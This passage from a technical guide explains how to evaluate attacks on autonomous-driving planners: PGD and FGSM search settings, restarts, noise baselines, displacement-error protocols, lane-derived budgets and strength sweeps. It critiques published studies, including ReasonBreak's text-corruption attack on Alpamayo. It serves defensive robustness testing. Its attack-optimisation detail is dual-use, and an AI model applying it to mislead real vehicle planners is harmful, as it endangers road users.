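| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.94 m |
| 4 | 1 | −0.50 | 1.45 m |
| 5 | 1 | −0.75 | 1.65 m |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 1.85 m |

PGD starts in the same direction as FGSM, but after one step the second component of the gradient is $0.2 - 0.25 = -0.05$, so PGD starts moving $\delta_2$ the other way. At step 5, the update would take $\delta_1$ to 1.25, and the projection returns it to 1. PGD's final error is more than seven times FGSM's under the same limit.

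The error is largest with both inputs at −1, where the plan ends 2.15 m to the right. PGD doesn't find this perturbation from the clean input because the clean plan is already slightly to the left, and moving it to the right would at first reduce the error. Starting from (−0.5, −0.5), PGD finds it in two steps.

Checking the four corners of the budget is enough to confirm that 2.15 m is this planner's maximum error. When one input is fixed, $s$ changes linearly with the other, so the largest error must be at a corner. A budget for 97 inputs has about $1.6\times10^{29}$ corners, and a real planner's largest error may not be at any of them.

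In real tests, as with the 5 cm of clean error, when the loss is the distance from the human path, the first gradient points in the direction that increases the clean plan's existing error, however small. When the loss is the squared plan shift, the gradient at the clean input is zero, so the search can't start there. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* starts PGD from zero perturbation, which can work if the loss compares the forecast with the recorded path. Zhang and colleagues start from a random perturbation, which works for either kind of loss.

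### Enough steps and enough starting points

A search from the clean input can reach the edge of the budget only if the number of steps times the step size is at least $\varepsilon$. The search may need more steps than this minimum. In the example, four steps of 0.25 would have been enough if PGD had never changed direction, but it needed six.

*Off the Rails* takes 20 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, enough to cover the distance to the limit five times. In the same paper, one planner's collision rate was 31.65% after 5 steps, 44.30% after 10, 51.90% after 25 and 60.76% after 50. Only the number of steps changed, so stopping after 5 would have given about half the collision rate found after 50.

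The paper's main results are probably too low because they come from searches of 20 steps, which the paper concludes are enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking such claims by doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes. In the paper, going from 25 to 50 steps added almost nine percentage points, so the search had not converged. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, since 20 steps took one to two seconds on a single graphics card. For images with a limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient searches to converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million.

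Running a search for more steps does not replace running it from more starting points. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an image classifier that was right on 57.4% of perturbed images. A 100-step search without restarts lowered this only to 57.2%, which suggests that the search had converged. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points on a subset of the images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

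Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses were all close together, although the perturbations themselves were far apart. Trying many starts can still fool the model on more images, even if the best start is only slightly better than a typical one, because a small increase in loss is enough to get a borderline image misclassified. Planners that select from a list of candidates have similar borderline cases. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier studies.

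When a test uses several starting points or search methods, the tester should keep the worst result for each scene and then average over scenes. Averaging each method's results first and reporting the most damaging method gives a lower figure, because different methods succeed in different scenes.

Comparing the PGD and FGSM results is also a useful check, and it needs no further computation. PGD can do everything FGSM can, so a weaker PGD result usually indicates a mistake. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found such a result in the published evaluation of a defence called Sabre, where the classifier was more accurate after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM.

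### Random noise of equal strength

A noise baseline applies random perturbations of the same strength to the same scenes. If these increase displacement error more than the perturbations found by the search, the search isn't working. If they increase it nearly as much, the planner is oversensitive to perturbations in general, and ordinary measurement errors may be enough to disrupt its plans.

Random noise and PGD perturbations can differ in strength at the same $\varepsilon$. Drawing each change uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ gives a root-mean-square change of only $0.58\,\varepsilon$, while PGD tends to push many values to the limit. Changing every value by exactly $\varepsilon$, with random signs, is a fairer comparison. The average error over the draws measures the typical effect of noise. If the worst draw causes a larger error than PGD, the search has missed a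 more damaging perturbation.

Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input, or a few hundred thousand on about a hundred inputs. In image classification, *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) tried 100,000 random perturbations on each image that had withstood 50 steps of PGD from 100 random starts. None of them changed a classification, so the test revealed no failures that PGD had missed.

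*Off the Rails* includes a baseline of this kind for its patch attack. Over all its driving logs, the planner DiffusionDrive had collisions in 1.3% of scenes without a patch, 2.2% with a random-texture patch and 13.6% with the optimised patch. Most of the increase therefore came from optimising the patch, not from its presence. The result is less clear for a single driving log. According to the text, the random patch left collision rates unchanged for all planners, but in the table DiffusionDrive's rate rises from 16.7% to 25.0%. All the collision rates for that log are multiples of one twelfth, so the difference was probably one extra collision in twelve scenes. For changes to pixel values, the paper's main comparison includes only other searches, so it doesn't show how much effect random pixel noise would have had.

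### When gradients mislead

For a planner that selects from a list of candidate paths, the gradient of the chosen path is usually zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves. *Off the Rails* gets around this by replacing the chosen path, during the search only, with a weighted average of all candidates:

$$\hat\tau = \sum_v w_v\,\tau^{(v)}, \qquad w_v = \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}$$

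Here $\tau^{(v)}$ is a candidate path, $\ell_v$ is its score, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours the highest score. The average changes smoothly with the scores, so it has a usable gradient. But it can be a path the planner would never choose. If one candidate passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may go through the obstacle. Displacement should therefore be measured by running the original planner on the perturbed input, as *Off the Rails* does to evaluate its attack.

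The alternative is a search that only runs the planner and compares the results. Zhang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of trial perturbations (ten in their case) and repeatedly moves them towards the best ones found so far. It did about as well as PGD on trajectory predictors, but the past paths in that comparison had only six positions, or twelve numbers. For images, Carlini and colleagues note that searches without gradients can need more than 100,000 runs of the network. *DTP-Attack* (2026) applies this type of search to trajectory predictors and reports better results than earlier searches that also had no access to the network's internals.

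A search without gradients has less information than PGD, so it should normally find smaller errors. If it finds larger ones, the gradients are misleading and the PGD result is too low. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) found this with some image classifiers in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Their search reduced accuracy about as much as PGD did, or significantly more, so the earlier PGD figures had overstated the robustness of some networks.

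### Every result is a lower bound

A search returns an input within the limit, so the displacement it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran a search from 100,000 starting points per image and still acknowledged that isolated perturbations with a much higher loss could exist.

Only a mathematical proof can show that no perturbation within the limit displaces the plan by more than a given distance. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but note that they often require a network designed for the purpose and cover only the specific inputs examined. Without a proof, a large displacement is still firm evidence against a planner, but a small one may only mean that the search was weak. "The plan moved by at most 20 cm" therefore means little unless the report also gives the search's number of steps, step size and number of starts.

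### Three planners on an Audi Q8

These checks can be applied to the open-loop test that Mohan and colleagues ran on an Audi Q8. The car had a lidar, six cameras and a precise positioning unit, and the driving software Autoware converted their data into the planners' 97 inputs. Each plan consisted of 20 waypoints.

All three planners learned from recordings of intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. The first is a simple network with two hidden layers of 512 units. The second is a transformer, which handles the car, the lane and each nearby object as separate items and learns how they relate. The third has the same structure as the simple network but was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its paths from human ones, a method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). "Adversarial" here refers to training against the second network, not to perturbed inputs.

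The researchers tested each planner at three crossings with clean inputs, FGSM and PGD, 27 combinations in all. The limit was 0.05 on every number, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01. The loss was the squared distance between the planned and the human path. On clean inputs, the ADE was between 0.049 and 0.068 m. The paper gives 0.08 as the upper limit for clean FDE too, but two entries in its table are slightly higher, at 0.081 and 0.085 m. The errors after the attacks, in metres, were:

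| Crossing | Planner | FDE after FGSM | ADE after PGD | FDE after PGD | FDE added by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple network | 1.90 | 3.24 | 5.30 | 5.24 |
| 1 | Transformer | 1.89 | 3.71 | 6.80 | 6.73 |
| 1 | GAIL | 1.92 | 3.60 | 5.85 | 5.79 |
| 2 | Simple network | 1.92 | 3.90 | 7.99 | 7.93 |
| 2 | Transformer | 1.93 | 3.28 | 5.36 | 5.30 |
| 2 | GAIL | 2.95 | 3.90 | 7.97 | 7.91 |
| 3 | Simple network | 1.90 | 3.61 | 5.88 | 5.80 |
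| 3 | Transformer | 1.91 | 3.73 | 6.81 | 6.75 |
| 3 | GAIL | 1.92 | 3.24 | 5.27 | 5.21 |

The search passes the basic checks. PGD produced 2.7 to 4.2 times the FDE of FGSM in every row, and its ten steps add up to twice the limit. It could still have missed considerably worse perturbations. An input value that moves the wrong way for three steps can't reach the opposite limit in the remaining seven, and the paper reports no random starts and no test with more steps. The true worst case at this limit may therefore be above 8 m.

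The comparison between planners is much weaker. The paper's claim that the simple network degrades most under PGD is true only at crossing 2. At crossings 1 and 3, the transformer does worst. The planner with the smallest added error is the simple network at crossing 1, the transformer at crossing 2 and GAIL at crossing 3. Averaged over the crossings, PGD added 6.32 m for the simple network, 6.26 m for the transformer and 6.30 m for GAIL. A spread of 6 cm does not support the paper's claim of "markedly different robustness profiles".

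The paper also reports that crossings with tighter curves or more complex geometry produce larger errors for all planners, but its results don't fully support this. Although Crossing 2 had the highest average error, the transformer had its smallest PGD error there.

The PGD results also repeat in an odd way, with nine combinations of planner and crossing giving only four distinct results. The simple network at crossing 1, the transformer at crossing 2 and GAIL at crossing 3 all have an ADE of about 3.25 m and an FDE of about 5.3 m. The other results nearly coincide in pairs: the transformer at crossings 1 and 3; GAIL at crossing 1 and the simple network at crossing 3; and the simple network and GAIL at crossing 2. Different networks in different traffic should not give such similar results, and the paper doesn't discuss the repetition. Perhaps a few inputs dominate the response in all three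 planners, or there may be an error in how the results were recorded, but the table alone isn't enough to determine which.

The test also collected new live data for each attack, so FGSM and PGD were applied to different moments of traffic. This is why the clean FDE of the simple network at crossing 1 appears as 0.048, 0.056 and 0.066 m in three rows of the original table. The paper doesn't report how many moments each figure is based on or how much the errors varied between them, so readers can't judge how much of the difference between two rows is due to chance.

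The size of the displacement is hard to interpret because the limit on raw values was tiny for speed and huge for lane curvature, and the attack also changed class labels and flags. Attacking one group of inputs at a time would show how much each group contributes to the displacement, and Mohan and colleagues list this as future work.

The paper also reports no noise baseline, which would have helped show whether the large displacements require a deliberate search. They would if the planners' response is spread over many inputs, because random errors of 0.05 would largely cancel. But if curvature alone accounts for most of the response, a random curvature error of the same size could move the path almost as far without an attacker. An engineer would fix these two faults in different ways. The study also tried only one perturbation strength, so it can't show whether the error builds up gradually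 or appears suddenly just below 0.05.

Accuracy on clean inputs did not protect any of these planners. All three stayed within about 9 cm of the human path on clean data, but in every combination PGD found a permitted change that moved the end of the plan by more than 5 m. Mohan and colleagues add that many of the perturbed paths left the lane or overshot a turn but were still smooth enough for a car to drive, so a check on acceleration alone would not reliably catch them. Before applying the 8 m figure to real sensor errors or a real attacker, researchers would have to repeat the test with a separate limit for each input and with random noise at the same limits.

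## Computing displacement error and setting a limit on it

The planners on the Audi stayed so close to the human path on clean inputs that Mohan and colleagues would have found almost the same displacements by measuring from the clean plan instead. Most planners are far less accurate, so the choice of reference can determine whether a test detects a failure.

### The human path or the clean plan

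Suppose the human driver kept to the middle of the lane. The planner's path runs 0.7 m to the left of the human path on the clean input and 0.7 m to the right on the perturbed input. The ADE against the human path is 0.7 m both times, so a test that reports only the increase in ADE would report zero, even though the plan has moved 1.4 m.

Let $h$ be the human path, $c$ the clean plan, $q$ the perturbed plan and $d$ the mean distance over the waypoints. The triangle inequality links the two errors to the plan shift $d(q,c)$:

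$$\big|\,d(q,h)-d(c,h)\,\big| \;\le\; d(q,c) \;\le\; d(q,h)+d(c,h)$$

The left side means that the error can't change by more than the plan has moved, so if the error increases by 2 m, the plan has shifted by at least 2 m. The plan can shift by more than the error changes, but the right side limits the shift to the sum of the two errors. If both errors are 0.7 m, the shift can be anything from 0 to 1.4 m, and if both are 2 m, it can be as large as 4 m.

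*MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines when one component of a driving planner matters. The component learns which parts of the scene deserve extra weight. Giving all parts equal weight in the finished planner moved the waypoints by 8.2 mm on average, so the mean error over the six waypoints could change by at most 8.2 mm. But a planner trained with equal weights from the start had an error 37 to 76 mm larger, depending on how the error is averaged. The learned weights therefore reduce error mainly through their effect on training.

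Priyadershi and Frtunikj report both kinds of measurement for Alpamayo R1. Darkening the camera images to 40% of their brightness raised the ADE by only 0.05 m, which could have been chance (p = 0.058), but the plan shift exceeded 5 m in 51.7% of the clips. The heaviest noise raised the ADE by 0.30 m, and the plan shift exceeded 5 m in 70.6% of the clips.

As written, the formula squares the distances at all 64 waypoints, adds them up and takes the root, so the 5 m is not a distance on the road. A plan that runs 0.625 m to one side throughout reaches 5 m, and so does one that drifts away steadily and ends about 1.1 m off. The paper's comment that 5 m is enough to leave several lanes doesn't follow from this formula. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives the root-mean-square shift per waypoint. This converts the average shift from 21.8 m to 2.7 m where the perturbation changed the model's written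 explanation, and from 4.1 m to 0.5 m where it didn't. These shifts are still large given that the ADE barely changed.

Some planners, including this one, generate their path partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run, which makes the comparison repeatable. It would also help to know how far apart two plans from the same unperturbed input are when their seeds differ, since we learn very little from a perturbation that moves the plan no further than that.

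The human path is only one acceptable way to drive, and Guan and colleagues note that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives. The plan shift does not measure whether the clean plan was good, so a planner that heads for the kerb with or without the perturbation gets a perfect score, while one whose plan is corrected by the perturbation gets a bad score. Reporting the clean error, the perturbed error and the plan shift together avoids both problems and takes almost no extra work, because the planner has already produced all the paths.

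### Two ways to average on nuScenes

Published errors on nuScenes, often labelled "L2" after the Euclidean norm, follow two protocols. Plans on this dataset usually have six waypoints, half a second apart, and papers report errors for 1, 2 and 3 seconds and the average of the three. UniAD's protocol takes the error at exactly 1, 2 and 3 seconds. VAD and an earlier planner, ST-P3, average all errors up to each of these times. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) traces the difference to the planners' official code.

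Take a plan whose six waypoints lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 m from the human path:

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD protocol | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 1.20 m | 0.67 m |
| VAD protocol | 0.15 m | 0.33 m | 0.57 m | 0.35 m |

The ordinary ADE of this plan is 0.57 m, which the table shows only as the VAD protocol's 3-second value. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the VAD-style average as a formula, and Li and colleagues work out the weights it puts on the six waypoints, which are 11, 11, 5, 5, 2 and 2 parts in 36. The first second counts for 61% of the result and the third for 11%. The low weight on the third second is a drawback in a perturbation test, because a small change of direction has its largest effect at the end of the plan. If a perturbation adds 1 m to the error of the last waypoint only, the UniAD average rises by 33 cm and the VAD average by less than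 6 cm.

Mixing the protocols can reverse a ranking. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* evaluates UniAD and VAD under both protocols. The average error is 1.03 m for UniAD and 1.22 m for VAD under UniAD's protocol, and 0.69 m and 0.72 m under VAD's. UniAD is better under either protocol, but a table that takes each planner's figure from its own protocol would list 1.03 m for UniAD and 0.72 m for VAD, making VAD look much better. Newer planners show a similar gap between protocols. For example, the error of *ExploreVLA* (2026) is 0.77 m under UniAD's protocol and 0.44 m under VAD's.

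The confusion may also affect published attack results. The study of module-wise adversarial training reported an error of 0.93 m for VAD after a PGD attack. That is less than VAD's clean error under the UniAD protocol, so it is probably a VAD-style average and not comparable with the 2.43 m reported for UniAD in the same study.

Collision rates also differ between the protocols because, according to *ActiveAD* (2024), UniAD counts only collisions with vehicles, while ST-P3 and VAD include pedestrians. Guan and colleagues advise grouping results by benchmark and type of measure instead of combining protocols in one table.

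### Planning horizon and waypoint spacing

Displacement error tends to grow with the length of the plan. If a perturbation makes the planner accelerate by 0.5 m/s² too much, the car is 0.25 m too far ahead after 1 second, 2.25 m after 3 seconds and 10.2 m after the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway work zones, scores planners at 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. The small version of VAD has an average error of 0.62 m on its daylight scenes and 1.30 m on nuScenes under the UniAD protocol. This difference doesn't show that work zones are easier, because *WorkIng* leaves out the third second, where errors are largest.

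Two plans of different length can be compared over the part they share. Their waypoints should also have the same time spacing. For a plan whose error grows steadily from 0 to 1 m over three seconds, the ADE is 0.58 m with two waypoints a second and 0.52 m with ten, because the sparser plan has no waypoints in the first half second, where the error is smallest.

### The best path or the chosen one

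Some planners and most modern predictors return several possible paths. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) scores only the one closest to the reference:

$$\mathrm{minADE} = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \mathrm{ADE}(\hat p^{(k)}, p)$$

The car can't choose its path this way, because the human path isn't available in advance. Suppose a planner offers one path with an error of 0.3 m and another with an error of 3 m. It selects the first on the clean input, but a perturbation makes it select the second. The error of the selected path rises from 0.3 to 3 m, while the minADE stays at 0.3 m. A perturbation test based on minADE misses every failure of this kind, which is the typical failure for planners that rank candidates.

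Using minADE also makes a planner look more accurate. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) report a minADE of 0.93 m for Alpamayo 1 on clean inputs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured an ADE of 2.00 m with a single plan from what appears to be the same model. The two studies used different clips, so not all of the difference comes from the measure. Trajectron++ returns several forecasts with probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues chose a better measure when they tested it by scoring the most probable forecast.

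### Metres or per cent

Zhang and colleagues' attack on trajectory predictors is the source of several conventions in this field and of a much-quoted figure, a 167% increase in ADE. This is the average percentage increase over ten combinations of predictor and dataset. The mean ADE over these combinations only doubled, from 3.9 to 7.8 metres. Averaging percentages gives more weight to combinations with a small clean error, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The average also combines different forecast horizons, 3 seconds on one dataset and 6 on another.

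Their results for Trajectron++ on nuScenes, with and without a map as input, show how much can depend on the choice:

| Version | Clean ADE | ADE after the attack | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without map | 5.31 m | 8.73 m | 3.42 m | 64% |
| With map | 2.69 m | 6.81 m | 4.12 m | 153% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the map makes the predictor more robust, and its error after the attack is lower with the map. But the attack added more error to the version with the map, both in metres and in per cent. The error after the attack matters more for safety, because a car relies on the perturbed output however accurate the clean output was. The percentage increase is the least useful of the three measures. In the Audi test, the FDE of the simple network at crossing 1 rose from 0.06 to 5.30 m, almost ninetyfold, and a better clean plan would have made that factor even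 larger.

### Sideways and lengthwise error

A plan that ends 2 m to the left may put the car in the next lane, whereas one that ends 2 m further along the same lane is usually harmless. ADE and FDE treat the two alike. To separate them, let $u_t$ be a vector of length 1 along the reference path at waypoint $t$, and $n_t$ one pointing to its left:

$$e_t^{\text{long}} = (\hat p_t - p_t)\cdot u_t \qquad\qquad e_t^{\text{side}} = (\hat p_t - p_t)\cdot n_t$$

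The squares of the two parts add up to the squared distance. A positive $e_t^{\text{long}}$ means the planned position is too far ahead, and a positive $e_t^{\text{side}}$ means it is too far left.

Zhang and colleagues introduced such a split for attacks on predictors. They used six measures: ADE, FDE, and the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. They also used each measure as the objective of a separate attack, because an attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left needs an error in that direction. On average, the attacks produced deviations of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m lengthwise.

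Their directional averages keep the sign, so a path that swerves 1 m left and then 1 m right has an average sideways deviation of zero. Planner tests that use these measures should also report the largest deviation on each side. The measures take the direction of travel from consecutive recorded positions, which doesn't work when the car is standing still. The lane direction from the map is a safer choice.

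On a bend, lengthwise error can look like sideways error. If the planned car follows the lane perfectly but is 5 m behind the reference position on a bend of 20 m radius, the formula gives 0.62 m of sideways error. Measuring sideways distance from the nearest point of the reference path, instead of from the reference position at the same moment, avoids this.

Lengthwise error depends heavily on speed. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes the influence of speed as a general weakness of L2 error. A plan that is 5% too fast ends 0.75 m too far ahead after three seconds at 5 m/s, and 2.25 m too far at 15 m/s. In a dataset with much fast driving, such errors can dominate the ADE and hide a smaller but more dangerous sideways drift.

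### Half a lane width as a yardstick

Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.85 m for forecasts because a larger deviation probably puts the last forecast position in another lane. The average deviation exceeded this threshold in 62.2% of their attacks. That share appears to include deviations along the direction of travel, for which lane width is irrelevant, and a car at 50 km/h covers 1.85 m in 0.13 seconds.

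The 1.85 m yardstick is also too high to serve as a safety limit, as one of the paper's cases shows. A car drove alongside the automated car, and the attack moved the other car's past positions by up to 0.5 m. The average leftward deviation of its forecast path rose from 0.18 to 1.27 m, still well below 1.85 m. But the forecast path now crossed the automated car's path, and under the planning rules of Apollo, an open-source driving system, the automated car would brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than the system allows in normal driving and enough to risk a rear-end collision.

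Duration also affects displacement error. On one dataset, the share of deviations above 1.85 m fell from 53.6% to 22% when a single perturbed path had to mislead every forecast over 3 seconds instead of just one. A planner's output needs a stricter limit in any case, because a car whose centre is half a lane width from the middle of its lane is already halfway into the next lane.

### Deriving a budget from the road

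The displacement-error budget should be the distance the plan can move before the car might leave its lane or hit something. For a lane of width $W$ and a car of width $w$, the sideways budget is

$$b_{\text{side}} = \frac{W-w}{2} - e_{\text{track}} - e_{\text{loc}}$$

where $e_{\text{track}}$ is how far the car may stray from its plan and $e_{\text{loc}}$ how wrong it may be about its own position. A car 1.7 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has $(3.5-1.7)/2 = 0.9$ m on each side. If the steering may be off by 0.2 m and the position by 0.1 m (both invented), 0.6 m remains.

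Subtracting both errors in full assumes that they can reach their maximum together and in the same direction. If they are independent, the root of the sum of their squares, 0.22 m, is a more typical total and leaves 0.68 m. Full subtraction suits a worst-case search better, since that search is also based on a worst-case assumption about the input. A heading error of 3° also reduces the margin by about 0.2 m at the front corners of a typical car.

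The result varies a lot between vehicles and roads. Before any deductions, a car 1.9 m wide in a 3 m lane has 0.55 m of clearance on each side, and a truck 2.5 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.5 m. One budget for a whole dataset will be too lax in some scenes and too strict in others.

This budget is measured from the middle of the lane, so the clean plan may already have used part of it. With a budget of 0.6 m, a clean plan 0.3 m left of the middle can move another 0.3 m to the left but 0.9 m to the right. In the opening example, both plans are 0.7 m from the middle, so both exceed the budget and the tester can't attribute the failure to the perturbation.

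The limit should apply to the largest sideways error at any waypoint, not to the ADE. A six-waypoint plan that drifts steadily to one side with an ADE of 0.6 m ends more than 1 m off.

Lengthwise, the limit comes from the gap to the car ahead. If $g_t$ is the gap at waypoint $t$ when the car follows the clean plan, and $r$ the distance the tester wants to keep in reserve, then

$$b_{\text{ahead}} = \min_t\,(g_t) - r$$

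At 50 km/h, a car following two seconds behind another has a gap of 27.8 m. Reserving one second's travel to react to sudden braking leaves 13.9 m as the limit on how far the car may go beyond its clean plan. If the car is instead about to stop 3 m behind a queue and the tester wants at least 1 m to remain, the limit is 2 m. Falling short of the clean plan is a concern because of the traffic behind. Extra braking of 3 m/s² for three seconds puts the car 13.5 m behind that plan, so a tester who accepts that much braking can use 13.5 m as the limit for falling short.

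### Thresholds and query counts in ReasonBreak

Many studies report an attack success rate instead of metres, meaning the share of scenes in which the displacement passed a threshold. This rate depends on the threshold and on how many perturbations the attacker may try. Suppose each random perturbation has a 5% chance of moving the plan by 0.5 m, a 1% chance of moving it by 1 m and a 0.1% chance of moving it by 2 m. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$:

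| Attempts | Over 0.5 m | Over 1 m | Over 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

The planner is the same in every cell.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which takes a short text instruction as well as camera images. They corrupted only the text, changing capital letters, scrambling words and adding wrong characters, as a faulty speech-to-text system might. In each of 195 scenes they tried up to 100 corrupted versions and stopped at the first success. An attack on the path succeeded if the minADE rose by more than 1 m above its value for the clean text. Since the clean value averages 0.93 m for Alpamayo 1, a successful attack typically leaves even the best path almost 2 m from the human one. A threshold of 1 m on the minADE itself would be much easier to meet, as many clean plans would exceed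 it.

The attack succeeded in 33.6% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5, and successful attacks took about 20 attempts on average. For both models, the success rate rose with more attempts and fell with stricter thresholds. Most of the curves had nearly levelled off by 100 attempts, which suggests that in many scenes corrupted text rarely or never moves the path that far. Longer text succeeded more often. For Alpamayo 1, the rate was 15.4% with 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), 33.6% with the usual 29 and 53.0% with 51. Unlike the corrupted text, correctly spelled instructions to drive dangerously lowered the average minADE slightly, to between 0.84 and 0.88 m.

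Alpamayo's output is partly random, so a tester who takes the best of 100 attempts with corrupted text should also run the clean text 100 times with different seeds, as a control, and count how often the minADE rises by 1 m. Only successes beyond that number are due to the corrupted text.

The paper's closed-loop test, with 50 clips in a simulator, has no search. The software corrupts the text once, at random, each time it calls the planner. The attack counts as successful if the car's position error exceeds that of the clean run by more than a threshold for at least four consecutive steps. The success rates for different thresholds were:

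| Model | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 72% | 58% | 50% | 44% | 32% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 48% | 34% | 30% | 26% | 20% |

The abstract gives the rate as 72%, but with a threshold of 3 m it would have been 32% for the same drives. Requiring the deviation to last longer made much less difference. With eleven consecutive steps instead of four, the rate for Alpamayo 1 at 0.5 m was still 68%. The 72% and the 33.6% from recorded data don't show that driving in closed loop doubles the risk, because the thresholds differ, and the 72% is based on the car's position while the 33.6% is based on the best of several planned paths.

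Teymoorianfard and colleagues publish these variations and ask others to state their thresholds and query counts, but their reason for choosing 1 m is weaker. They call it physically meaningful "while still yielding measurable attack success", which makes the choice depend partly on the result. In the scenes where the open-loop attack on Alpamayo 1 succeeded, 15.6% of the perturbed plans led to a collision, compared with 9.8% of the clean ones, so most plans that exceeded the threshold didn't lead to a collision. A limit derived from the road would have treated sideways and forward displacement differently. For a 1.7 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane, an extra metre to the side is too much, while an extra metre forward at 50 km/h usually isn't, and minADE doesn't distinguish between them.

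## Raising the strength step by step and reading the curve

The attack success rates in *ReasonBreak* depended on the threshold and on how many corrupted texts the attacker could try. The result also depends on the maximum perturbation size if the test sets one, and many published attacks use only one maximum. Testing at a single strength can't show whether the plan drifts away steadily as the perturbation grows or stays put until it suddenly jumps. Two planners that fail equally often at 8/255 may also differ greatly at 2/255. Testers therefore run a sweep, which repeats the same test at a series of strengths.

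### Running the sweep

Testers should use the same scenes at every strength, so that differences in traffic can't affect the comparison. In the Audi test, each attack ran on different moments of driving, which made small differences between the results hard to interpret. Testers should also keep the norm, the cameras, the planner's random seed and the displacement-error budget the same.

The sweep starts with all the test software running and the perturbation limit set to 0. A planner without random elements should then return exactly its clean plan. If it doesn't, something else in the test, such as image compression, is altering the input. If the planner generates its path partly at random, the zero-strength runs should use several seeds.

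Every other strength needs a run with random noise of equal strength alongside the search. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) left out random noise when they compared six attack methods in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used each method to perturb images for TransFuser, a planner that combines camera and lidar data, then gave the images to SimLingo, a planner based on a vision-language model. The average plan shift was between 1.19 and 1.34 m for all six methods, although one of them only changed the colours. Such similar results suggest that almost any disturbance of this size moves SimLingo's plan by more than a metre, but confirming this would require a run with random noise.

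Doubling the strength at each step covers a wide range with few runs. For camera pixels, six runs cover 1/255 to 32/255. Testers can then add strengths where the results change quickly. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole levels, so a change of less than half a level disappears when software saves the image. The largest strength should be well above the budget that matters in practice, because results there help show whether the search still works.

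Testers have to repeat the search at each strength, since the most damaging perturbation can change direction as the limit grows. In the invented planner with two inputs, the largest FDE within a limit of 0.1 comes from raising both inputs, but within a limit of 1 it comes from lowering both. Finding the perturbation once and scaling it up gives a very different curve:

| Limit | Largest FDE within the limit | FDE after scaling up the perturbation found at 0.1 |
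|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
| 0.3 | 0.40 m | 0.32 m |
| 0.5 | 0.80 m | 0.40 m |
| 1 | 2.15 m | 0.25 m |

A true worst-case curve can't fall as strength increases, because every perturbation allowed at one strength is also allowed at all larger ones. The fall at the end of the right-hand column therefore means that the search missed a worse perturbation, not that the planner copes better with stronger ones. Testers can prevent such falls by starting each search from the perturbation found at the previous strength, as well as from random points, and keeping the old perturbation if the search finds nothing worse. The step size should grow in proportion to the limit, or the search will run out of steps before it can reach the larger limit.

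For each strength, the plot should show the median displacement, an upper percentile such as the 95th, and the share of scenes over the displacement-error budget. The mean is a poor substitute because it rises by 0.5 m whether every plan moves by 0.5 m or one plan in twenty moves by 10 m and the rest do not move.

### The critical strength of a scene

The critical strength of a scene is the smallest tested strength at which the plan exceeds the displacement-error budget or fails a safety check. The table gives the largest sideways displacement, in metres, for five invented scenes in which the clean plan runs along the middle of the lane. The budget is 0.6 m.

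| Scene | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Critical strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 8/255 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4/255 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 16/255 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2/255 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | above 16/255 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 8/255 |
| Share over 0.6 m | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | |

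The share over the budget rises by the same amount at every step, even though the plans in scenes B and C don't move until they jump by about 2 m. So a smooth curve for a whole dataset isn't evidence that the planner responds smoothly in any one scene. Only the results for individual scenes can show that, so testers should publish them along with the curve.

Scene E never fails, so it has no critical strength. Setting the value to 16/255, or leaving the scene out, would make the planner look weaker than it is. The median can still be computed as long as fewer than half of the scenes never fail. Scenes that already exceed the budget at zero strength should be counted separately, because the perturbation didn't cause those failures.

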